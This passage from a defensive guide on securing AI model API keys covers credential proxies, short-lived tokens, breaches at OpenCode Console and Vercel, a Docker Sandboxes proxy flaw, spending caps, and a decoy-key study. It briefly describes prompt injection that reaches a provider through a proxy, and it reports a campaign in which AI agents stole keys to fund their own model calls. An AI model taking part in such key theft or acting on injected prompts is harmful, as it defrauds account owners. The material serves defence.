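A proxy is another program to patch, and if it stops, every agent behind it stops too. Tools that read a key from their own settings may need a dummy value to start. Collabnix's *1Password Credential Injection* describes a setup where the real key stays in the 1Password password manager, the agent receives only a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the key for approved domains. This combines a secret store with a proxy, and for a developer like Ines it is probably the best option that doesn't require running a server.

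### Short-lived tokens

A fixed key proves only that whoever sent it has the key. An identity-based token proves that a particular server or person recently identified themselves, and it expires, often within an hour. For the support team's server, it works like this:

1. The cloud platform gives the server an identity, and an administrator decides what that identity may do, for example call two models.
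2. The framework asks the platform for a signed statement of that identity.
3. The framework sends the statement to the model provider's token service, which checks the signature and the administrator's rules.
4. The service returns an access token with an expiry time.
5. The framework sends the token with each model call and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

When the model provider is also the team's cloud provider, steps 2 to 4 usually happen in one request. In either case the team has no provider key to save, copy or commit.

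Google, Amazon and Microsoft support such tokens for the models they host. These include Anthropic's Claude on Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, and OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure, so a team can often switch to tokens without switching models. OpenAI and Anthropic have more recently introduced a similar exchange for direct customers, called workload identity federation. A team should check that both its account and its tool support this exchange, because many AI tools still accept only a fixed key. If the provider or the tool accepts nothing else, a proxy can hold the fixed key while the tools log in to the proxy with short-lived tokens.

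A one-hour token copied by an attacker at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average, while a copied fixed key works until somebody cancels it. But an attacker who keeps control of the server can request new tokens for as long as the server can, so expiry helps only once the team has shut the attacker out.

A browser login may not give the same protection. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex let developers sign in instead of pasting a key, but the agent stores a session that can last for days or weeks. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined 7 GB of data that malware had stolen from 5,871 machines and criminals released in August 2026. The data included dozens of valid keys in plain text and thousands of live session tokens for technology and AI companies. Okta sells login software, and some of the sessions were for ordinary email and office accounts, so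 these counts are weak evidence about AI tools alone. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026), Anthropic has confirmed that thieves use stolen Claude sessions to run up usage on other people's accounts without a password. For some agents, Docker Sandboxes keeps the sign-in on the host, so the session never enters the sandbox.

### The OpenCode Console breach

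OpenCode Console is a credential proxy, run by another company, that lets a team share access to AI models. An administrator saves the team's provider keys there, and Console adds them to each member's requests, so the members never see them.

On 16 October 2026, someone got into a legacy Console system that OpenCode was retiring. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reports that the provider keys saved in affected workspaces may have been exposed. OpenCode linked the incident to a distillation attack, which uses a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Such an attacker needs to make many calls, preferably on other people's accounts.

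OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users and that everyone affected had linked outside providers, but it didn't give a total. Its chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users in July for OpenCode as a whole. Most of them probably don't use Console, in which case 1.4% of 13 million would greatly overstate the number of victims. A co-founder said the breach involved only Console, not OpenCode itself. Developers who kept their keys only on their own machines were therefore unaffected.

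A provider key shared by a team can be safer in a hosted service than on laptops. Suppose 50 developers each keep a copy of the same key, and each laptop has an independent 2% chance per year of a compromise that exposes it. The chance that at least one copy leaks in a year is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If a hosted service has a 5% chance per year of a breach that exposes the key, the team is much safer using the service. A developer working alone is safer keeping the key on a laptop, where the risk is 2% instead of 5%. On these invented figures, central storage is safer when three or more people share a key.

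The calculation leaves out how much a central service attracts attackers. One break-in can yield the keys of thousands of teams, and a model gateway such as LiteLLM concentrates keys in the same way on a smaller scale. GitGuardian's researchers found that a single flaw in Smithery, which hosts MCP servers, gave control of more than 3,000 servers and access to the keys of thousands of customers. They reported the flaw before publishing, but criminals look for such flaws too.

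A team that uses a hosted service can limit the loss by giving the service a key that nothing else uses. The team should also delete its keys from services it has stopped using, and ask what happens to saved keys when the operator moves to a new system. In OpenCode's case, the keys were still in the old system.

### Stores whose operator can't read the keys

A month later, an attacker who had taken over the GitHub account of an employee at the password manager 1Password pushed malicious code to the company's servers and downloaded customer records, according to Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026). The records included names, email addresses and some account recovery tokens, but no vault contents. ITPro's *1Password breach* quotes the company's explanation that it encrypts vaults "with keys that only you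 hold", so its servers never have the keys needed to open them.

That account comes from 1Password itself, and outside experts were still checking its work when it published. But the design makes the claim plausible, because malicious code on the servers could copy only what the servers could read. The protection would be weaker if an attacker changed the apps that customers use to open their vaults, because, as PCQuest's *1Password breach* points out, the encryption depends on the integrity of the software that handles the keys.

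OpenCode Console could not have worked this way, because a service that calls a model on a customer's behalf has to be able to read the customer's key. An intruder who gets far enough into the service can read it too. A team that wants to manage keys centrally in a store whose operator can't read them has to add the key to requests on its own machines, as 1Password and Docker's proxy do together.

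### Vercel and variables marked sensitive

Vercel hosts web applications for other companies, many of which store their provider keys there as environment variables. In March 2026, according to Trend Micro, an attacker used a login token stolen from the AI company Context.ai to get into a Vercel employee's Google account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and began going through customers' variables. Vercel announced the breach on 19 April.

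Customers could mark a variable as sensitive. Their own applications could still use the value, but nobody could read it back through Vercel's control panel. The intruder read unmarked variables, but Vercel found no evidence that the intruder had read any marked ones.

Encrypting stored values protects them from someone who steals a disk, but not from someone using an employee's access to a system that decrypts them. Marking a value protected it by removing the option to display it. The mark would not have protected a key from an attacker inside the customer's application, which receives both marked and unmarked values. Customers also had to know about the setting and use it for every key.

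One customer said on X that OpenAI had warned them about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement. Trend Micro notes that this rests on a single source, and the key could have leaked somewhere else. If it came from Vercel, the attacker had at least nine days before most customers knew they needed new keys. A short-lived token copied on 10 April would have expired long before the announcement, although the attacker could have copied a newer one while they still had access.

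### CVE-2026-136998: a proxy that didn't check the destination

On 30 November 2026, Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs described a flaw in Docker Sandboxes' credential proxy. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* explains that a third-party kit could legitimately obtain a developer's approval and then, after an update, send the developer's real key to an attacker.

The proxy had recorded which destinations the developer approved but didn't enforce them. According to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the flaw affected third-party kits in versions from 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0. When a changed kit requested a key, the proxy checked that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, but not that the request was going there. The sandbox worked as intended, and the key never entered it.

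Thirteen built-in services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub, shared the faulty code. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* reports that Docker's log recorded only an allowed connection, not that the proxy had attached a key. An administrator reading the log after a theft would have seen nothing unusual. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

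An attacker needed the developer to have approved the service earlier, and then to start the modified kit. Several controls could have broken that chain before Docker released its fix:

| Control | Would it have kept the key from the attacker? |
|---|---|
| The sandbox around the agent | No. The proxy that sent the key was outside it. |
| Approving each kit once | No. The harmful change came after the approval. |
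| Keeping the kit at a reviewed version | Yes, if the tool really loaded that version. |
| A firewall that lets the proxy contact only the providers' own addresses | Yes, though such a rule is awkward to maintain on a laptop. |
| Short-lived tokens instead of fixed keys | No, but the stolen token would soon have expired. |

Version 0.55.0 enforces approved destinations separately for keys and browser logins. It treats an approval with no recorded destination as missing, so old approvals don't carry over automatically.

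Credential proxies are still worth using despite this flaw. If the developer had put the key directly in the sandbox, a malicious kit could have read it without exploiting a flaw and would only have needed a way to send it out. With the proxy, the attacker depended on a mistake that one update corrected. Before trusting a proxy, a team can test for this kind of flaw by storing a dummy key, having the sandbox contact a server the team owns that isn't on the approved list, and checking that the key doesn't arrive.

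### What an attacker can still do through a proxy

Even a working proxy adds the key to an attacker's requests, because it can't distinguish requests caused by the developer from those caused by a prompt injection. An attacker who controls the support team's framework can run their own prompts on the team's account, and each one reaches the provider as a normal, authenticated request.

The same problem occurs with other credentials. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*, a Japanese article about a Docker blog post, explains that Docker Sandboxes keeps SSH keys outside the virtual machine but lets code inside it request logins that use them. Malicious code can therefore use a key while the sandbox is running, even though it can't take the key away. With an SSH key or a GitHub token, that may be enough to do lasting damage, because an attacker could use one successful login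 to change a project's code, and the change would remain after the attacker had gone.

The main benefit of keeping a model provider's key out of files and out of the tool is that misuse ends when the break-in does. If an intruder takes over the support team's server at 6 pm on a Friday and the team shuts them out at 9 am on Monday, the intruder can misuse the key for at most 63 hours.

| What the framework holds | When the stranger's calls stop |
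|---|---|
| A fixed key | When the team cancels the key |
| A one-hour token | By 10 am on Monday |
| Nothing, because a proxy adds the key | At 9 am on Monday |

If the team doesn't suspect the theft until a bill arrives 30 days after the break-in, the stranger has had the key for 720 hours, more than 11 times as long as with the proxy. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, nobody noticed for weeks after thieves took a key from a server belonging to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the thieves used $600,000 of credits.

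A proxy does not prevent misuse during the first 63 hours, which is long enough for an automated program to make a very large number of calls. The team can limit that misuse by configuring the proxy to forward only requests to the models the team's flows use, and to refuse requests that manage files or accounts. The stranger can still call the permitted models, so the team also needs a spending cap to limit those calls.

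## Limiting what a stolen key can do, and replacing it

Whether an intruder copies a key or makes calls through a proxy, the damage depends on what the provider lets the key do and how long the intruder can use it. Owners can set most of these limits in advance.

| Control | What it does | Harm it limits | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Restricts a key to certain operations or projects | Reading files, managing the account, using other projects | Anything the tool itself needs to do |
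| Spending cap | Refuses requests once spending reaches a set amount | The bill | Spend up to the cap, and read any data the key opens |
| Address restriction | Refuses requests from unlisted IP addresses | Use of a copied key on the thief's own machine | Make calls from the compromised server |
| Expiry | Ends a key on a date set in advance | Use long after the theft | Use the key before that date |
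| Rotation | Moves the tools to a new key and retires the old one | Long use of a key nobody knows is stolen | Use the key until the next replacement |
| Revocation | Cancels a key immediately | All further use of that key | Keep data already copied, and use other stolen keys |

People often confuse rotating a key with revoking it. If a team gives its tools a new key without revoking the old one, a thief can still use the stolen key.

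Deleting a leaked key from a file doesn't revoke it. The security company Flare found more than 10,000 images with leaked secrets on Docker Hub, a public registry of container images (Morag, 2025, *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*). Techzine reports that about 25% of the developers removed the leaked secret, but 75% of those who did left the key working.

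### Scope, addresses and expiry

OpenAI offers three levels of permission for a key: All, Restricted and Read Only. All is the default, according to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*, so a developer who doesn't change the setting gets a key with full permissions. The key dialog doesn't show these choices for service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people, so a team has to limit the permissions of the service account itself.

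The support team's framework only needs to send prompts and receive answers. If its key is restricted to those actions, a thief could run up a bill but couldn't read files the company had uploaded to OpenAI for other work.

Anthropic divides a company's account into workspaces. Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains that a key tied to one workspace can use only the files, batches of requests and skills stored there. If Ines's experiments and the support server have separate workspaces, a key stolen from her laptop can't open the server's files. A key that isn't tied to a workspace works in every workspace its owner can use, so it is a poor choice for a tool.

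Each Google key belongs to a project and inherits that project's spending limits. Google Cloud also lets owners restrict a key to particular services and IP addresses. With any of the three providers, the simplest arrangement is a separate project or workspace for each tool. OpenAI doesn't support people sharing a key, and if each tool has its own key, revoking one stops only that tool.

Administrators also have admin keys, which manage the account itself. Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key* explains that Claude Console admin keys have no selectable scopes, so each has full access to the administrative functions. A tool that only calls models does not need an admin key.

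An address restriction is most useful for a server. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, OpenAI rejects requests from unlisted addresses even if they include a valid key. The support server has one fixed address, so its list needs only one entry, and a key copied from its environment variables would fail on the stranger's computer. The restriction would also have helped against the Docker Sandboxes flaw, because an OpenAI key sent to the attacker's server would have worked only from the developer's network.

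Ines's home IP address changes, so she would have to send her calls through the company's VPN. Allowing the VPN's address would also admit every colleague's laptop. At OpenAI, a project's own list replaces the organisation's list instead of adding to it, so a project with a very wide list escapes a strict company rule. Changes to a list can take 15 minutes to apply. The list doesn't cover sign-in to OpenAI's website, so a thief with an administrator's browser session could still reach the settings.

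A token stolen from a Cloudflare customer's build system had no address restriction and no rate limit, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. Investigators counted about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, though Cloudflare didn't confirm that any succeeded. Restricting the token to the build system's addresses would have blocked all of these requests unless the attacker sent them from that system.

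Expiry protects owners who don't know about a theft. If a key lasts L days, and a thief copies it at a random moment and waits w days before using it, the chance that the key still works is 1 − w/L, or zero if w is longer than L. After a 30-day wait, a key with a one-year life still works 92% of the time, one with a 90-day life works 67% of the time, and one with a 30-day life never works. Expiry does little to stop a thief who uses the key within the hour.

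Owners can be unaware of a leak for a long time. In *Keys on Doormats*, Nurullah Demir of Stanford University and colleagues scanned about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials on public pages. Such credentials stayed exposed for an average of 12 months, according to an article from The Register reposted on SoylentNews. After the researchers began contacting the owners, the number of exposed credentials fell by half in about two weeks. Many of the developers hadn't known their keys were exposed, so the keys would have stopped working sooner only if they'd had an expiry date.

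OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends expiry dates and says administrators can set a maximum lifetime for all new keys. Anthropic's admin keys also get an expiry date when an administrator creates them. However, a tool stops working if the team forgets to replace its key in time. For a planned rotation, OpenAI recommends creating the new key, moving the applications to it, checking that it works and only then revoking the old one. This avoids an outage, but it is the wrong order when an intruder may still be in the tool.

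### Caps that stop spending and alerts that only warn

A setting called a "budget" or "limit" might only send an email. All three providers now offer caps as well as alerts, but the caps differ in what they cover and how quickly they act.

| Setting | What happens at the set amount | Period | Possible overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | OpenAI sends a notification, and calls continue | Monthly | Unlimited |
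| OpenAI hard spend limit | Requests fail with an error | Monthly | Slight |
| Anthropic workspace spend limit | Caps the workspace's spending; alerts are a separate setting | Monthly | Not stated |
| Google project cap for its Gemini models | Caps the project's spending | Monthly | About 10 minutes of charges, more for long-running tasks |
| Google Cloud spend cap budget | Pauses one service in one project | Monthly | Requests in progress finish, and the owner pays for any excess |
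| Google prepaid balance | At $0, every key on the billing account stops | Until the owner adds credit | Small negative balance |

An administrator can easily set a spending cap in OpenAI without enforcing it. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, they have to enter a monthly amount and then turn on "Enforce a hard limit". Projects can now have hard limits too, though older advice may say otherwise. In *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user explains that project budgets only trigger warnings and don't stop spending, which was once correct.

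Anthropic's documentation describes its workspace limit as a cap on monthly spending but doesn't explain what happens to requests once a workspace reaches it. A team can find out for a few dollars by setting a low limit on a test workspace and continuing to make calls after reaching it.

Google has several overlapping caps on Gemini API spending. Google's *Billing* lists an account-wide maximum of $250 a month for the lowest paid tier, $2,000 for the next and at least $20,000 for the highest. These are a poor substitute for a cap the owner chooses, because the maximum rises automatically as the account ages and pays more, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. A prepaid balance is a good cap for a small user, unless the owner turns on automatic top-ups. Anyone who uses automatic top-ups should set a limit on their monthly total, which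 Google allows.

Delays can be expensive when a thief is spending quickly. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* cites a developer who reported that charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes after the developer had deleted all their keys, though some of that may have been earlier use appearing late on the bill. At that rate, a 10-minute delay would add $100, which is tolerable for a company but unpleasant for a student.

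A cap also fails if somebody removes it. When a Google Cloud cap stops a service, an administrator can lift the cap to get the service running again. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that a lifted cap doesn't trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount. If the administrator mistakes a thief's usage for a busy day, the thief can keep spending without a project cap for the rest of the month. A thief with an OpenAI admin key can also remove a cap, since OpenAI's *Spend Limit* shows that a single request with that key deletes the organisation's hard limit.

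### A theft at 03:00

Suppose a thief steals the support team's key at 03:00 and spends a steady $150 an hour with it until the team notices at 09:00. The loss is $900. A hard cap of $50 a day would stop the calls at 03:20 and limit the loss to $50.

The table also shows what happens if nobody notices for 30 days. It assumes that the theft happens on the first of a 31-day month, that the team spends nothing itself, and that caps work instantly.

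| What the team has set | Noticed at 09:00 the same day | Noticed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $900 | $108,000 |
| An alert at $50, and somebody who revokes the key an hour later | $200 | $200 |
| An alert at $50 that nobody reads | $900 | $108,000 |
| A hard cap of $1,500 a month | $900 | $1,500 |
| A hard cap of $50 a day | $50 | $1,550 |

The monthly cap doesn't reduce the loss on the first morning because the thief hasn't reached it by 09:00. It would have helped more on the 28th, when the team's own spending had used up most of it. The loss under the daily cap is slightly higher over 30 days because the theft spans 31 calendar days. If enforcement took 10 minutes, as it can at Google, the thief would spend another $25 each time either cap triggered.

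The providers' documented caps are monthly, so a team that wants a daily cap needs a workaround. For a $50 daily cap, an administrator can reset the monthly limit every morning to the amount already spent plus $50. Doing this by hand is tedious, and automating it requires an admin key, which the team should keep away from any AI tool. A model gateway such as LiteLLM can give each virtual key a daily budget, but a thief who steals the provider key can bypass these budgets by calling the provider directly.

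A rate limit is often easier. Anthropic lets administrators cap how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a workspace uses per minute. If the team never needs more than 100,000 input tokens a minute and sets the cap there, then at $5 per million tokens a thief could spend at most $30 an hour on input, or $180 by 09:00.

OpenAI warns that caps also stop legitimate requests. After 03:20, the support team's customers get no answers. A stranger could also reach the cap every night just to cause trouble. For most teams an outage is still better than an unlimited bill, but a hospital using the same framework to sort urgent messages might prefer a high cap and an alert that wakes somebody up.

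### Decoy keys in 300 public containers

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University tested what thieves do with stolen keys, in work that appeared in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* reports that over four months they published 300 copies of the official image of nginx, a common web server, each containing decoy keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

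The researchers put the first 100 images on Docker Hub without advertising them. The fastest bot used an AWS key 7.86 seconds after publication, and the median was 51 seconds. Bots had used 93% of the AWS keys within five minutes and all of them within 15. Docker Hub's download counter runs five to six minutes late, so a publisher watching it would usually have seen no downloads until after the first use. The researchers concluded that a key is, for practical purposes, compromised as soon as it is published.

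The bots almost never ran the images. The researchers had placed hidden signals in the images that would fire if someone built, started or opened a container, and only three fired in the whole experiment. The researchers think the bots watch a public list of new images and read each image's build history to guess which layers (the stacked parts of an image) contain secrets. The bots then download only those layers and search them for text that looks like a key.

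Over the four months, more than 5,000 IP addresses made over 140,000 calls with the AWS keys. Nearly all the bots first used the key to look up its owner in AWS, and about half of the addresses did nothing more.

The thieves tested the model keys early but spent the money later. They used the OpenAI keys in small bursts after each image release, then not at all for several weeks. About a month after the last release, one key received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which used more than 18 million input tokens and the rest of the account's balance. Thieves used up the Anthropic keys' balance in one day, after the researchers updated the images on day 8. The researchers suspect that the finders sold working keys to buyers who used them later, but they call this speculation.

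Nobody can revoke a published key before the first bot tests it, but a developer who revoked an OpenAI key the next morning would have avoided most of the bill. A key that expired two weeks after the last release would have been useless to whoever drained it a month later. An alert on the number of requests would probably have missed the theft, since 143 requests a day is modest. An alert on tokens or cost would have had a better chance, because the requests averaged about 126,000 input tokens.

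In the second round, the researchers spread 200 images across eight registries under varied names. On Docker Hub, images whose names suggested sensitive systems got more than twice as many downloads as those with bland names. Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys in this round had restricted permissions, and none of those keys received a call that consumed tokens. The researchers concluded that the bots could tell restricted keys from open ones.

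That is good evidence that scoping a key makes it less attractive to people who collect keys in bulk, but weaker evidence about the support team's key. Help Net Security doesn't specify what the restricted keys were allowed to do, and if they couldn't call models, they would have attracted no buyers anyway. The support team's key has to call models, so even the tightest useful scope leaves a thief something to sell. The article also doesn't give the number of restricted keys, and the evidence is weaker if there were only a few.

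The researchers also published their keys, while the intruders on Langflow servers took theirs from running tools. An intruder inside a tool can make calls from the server's own address and see what the key is for. Such thieves may not wait weeks either. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon traced from 3 October 2026. Attackers ran AI agents on Artex, an open-source security-testing tool, to take keys from exposed applications such as LiteLLM. The agents checked each key, added the working ones to a shared pool, and used the pool to pay for their own model calls while they looked for more keys.

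In one campaign described by Amazon, the operators told the agents to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. How much a key can access therefore seems to matter to these thieves, though nobody has measured how often they discard a restricted one. Amazon's account is based on the agents' records, which its decoy servers captured, and Amazon warns that some of the targets in them may not have been breached.

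The experiment cost the researchers only about $60, because the accounts held small balances and stopped when the money ran out.

### When an exposed tool has no fix

Suppose a notice published at 10:00 on Tuesday describes a flaw in the support team's framework that lets strangers run code. No fix exists, and the team finds that the port is open to the internet. The team should assume that someone has already broken in and take these steps in order.

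1. **Cut access.** The team blocks traffic to and from the server with the cloud provider's firewall, apart from one path for its own administrator. Blocking outgoing traffic matters because an intruder may have left a program that connects outwards, as the altered Claude Code extension did. If the server held a cloud login, the team revokes that login in the same minutes, since an intruder could use it to reopen the firewall. The team should leave the machine running until it has copied the evidence, because switching it off erases its memory.

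2. **Keep the logs.** The team copies the records of the firewall, the proxy, the framework and the secret store to another machine. Logs kept elsewhere are more trustworthy, since an intruder may have edited those on the server. After attackers published malicious images of KICS, a security scanner, Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) told users to search their outgoing-traffic logs for connections to the attackers' domain. Without those logs, a team can't tell a server that installed the malware from one that also sent out its secrets.

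3. **Switch off the affected function.** If the notice names a feature, such as Langflow's public flows or its automatic login, the team disables it before letting anyone back in. Sometimes there is nothing to disable, as with the Langflow flaws of October, for which IBM offered no workaround. The framework should then stay off, or accept connections only from the few employees who need it.

4. **Revoke and replace every key the tool held.** This includes database passwords, SSH keys, tokens for connected accounts and the secret with which the framework signs its own logins, as well as the provider keys. A stolen administrator's token, like the 365-day ones that Langflow handed out, can otherwise outlast the flaw. The new keys should go onto a rebuilt server. Anthropic lets owners disable a key or delete it permanently, and disabling is the better choice while the team is still working out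 which tools use it.

5. **Check the bills from the first possible date.** That is the day when the server first had both the flawed version and an open port. For the support team it falls in spring, on the contractor's weekend, and not on the Tuesday of the notice. The team should look again a few days later, because Google Cloud's actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. It should also report unfamiliar charges to the provider quickly, as OpenAI advises.

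If a team replaces stolen keys while the intruder's program is still running on the server, the program can read the new keys too. Most teams will be tempted to replace the keys first, because a stolen key feels urgent and a new one takes two minutes to create. Suppose a team saves new keys in the framework's settings at 10:05, and the intruder's program reads them at 10:06. At 10:30 the team closes the port and believes the incident is over, but the intruder has the new keys and the team has no plan to replace them.

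A secret store or a credential proxy doesn't change the order, because an intruder inside the framework can still use either one until the team cuts access.

Revoking the old keys, by contrast, gives the intruder nothing. If two people are available, one should close the firewall while the other revokes the keys. If only one person is available, the firewall should come first, because an intruder who notices that a key has stopped working may use the remaining access to delete data or hide a way back in.

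With this order, the support team's customers get no answers from 10:00 until the team has rebuilt the server, which may take a day. If the server's logs are complete and show no connections from strangers, the team can reasonably skip the rebuild, but should still replace the keys. Replacing a key takes minutes if only one tool uses it, but can take days if nobody knows how many tools use it.

### Stolen keys after the TeamPCP arrests

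On 27 August 2026, Australian police announced that they had charged two men, aged 21 and 23, who allegedly belong to TeamPCP, the group blamed for the LiteLLM compromise. The Australian Federal Police alleged that the syndicate "created malicious open-source software to rob thousands of global businesses" (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). The police worked with the FBI, according to the press conference transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026).

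The police estimate that the group hit more than 1,000 organisations and took over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. The FBI's Brett Leatherman said more cautiously that the code "potentially compromised" more than a thousand organisations, Cyber Daily reports. The credential figure may include passwords that their owners have since changed and many copies of the same secret. GitGuardian found such copies on the machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2.

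The arrests don't cancel any of those credentials. eSecurityPlanet's *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* warns that leaked credentials remain a problem as long as they work. In the article, Nick Ascoli of Flare calls TeamPCP "a loose-knit group" and says it is too early to conclude that it is gone. Flare gains from such warnings because it sells monitoring for leaked credentials, but the warning doesn't depend on Flare's judgement, because a provider accepts a valid key from anyone who meets the key's restrictions, and the police can't know who else has a copy.

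Anyone who installed one of the group's malicious releases and hasn't revoked the keys on that machine should do so now, even if the bills look normal. The decoy OpenAI keys looked unused for weeks before somebody emptied the account. After the KICS attack, Docker also advised deleting the malicious images from local caches and mirrors, because downloading a clean copy doesn't remove them. If a build server still runs a cached malicious image, the malware can steal any new keys the team saves there.
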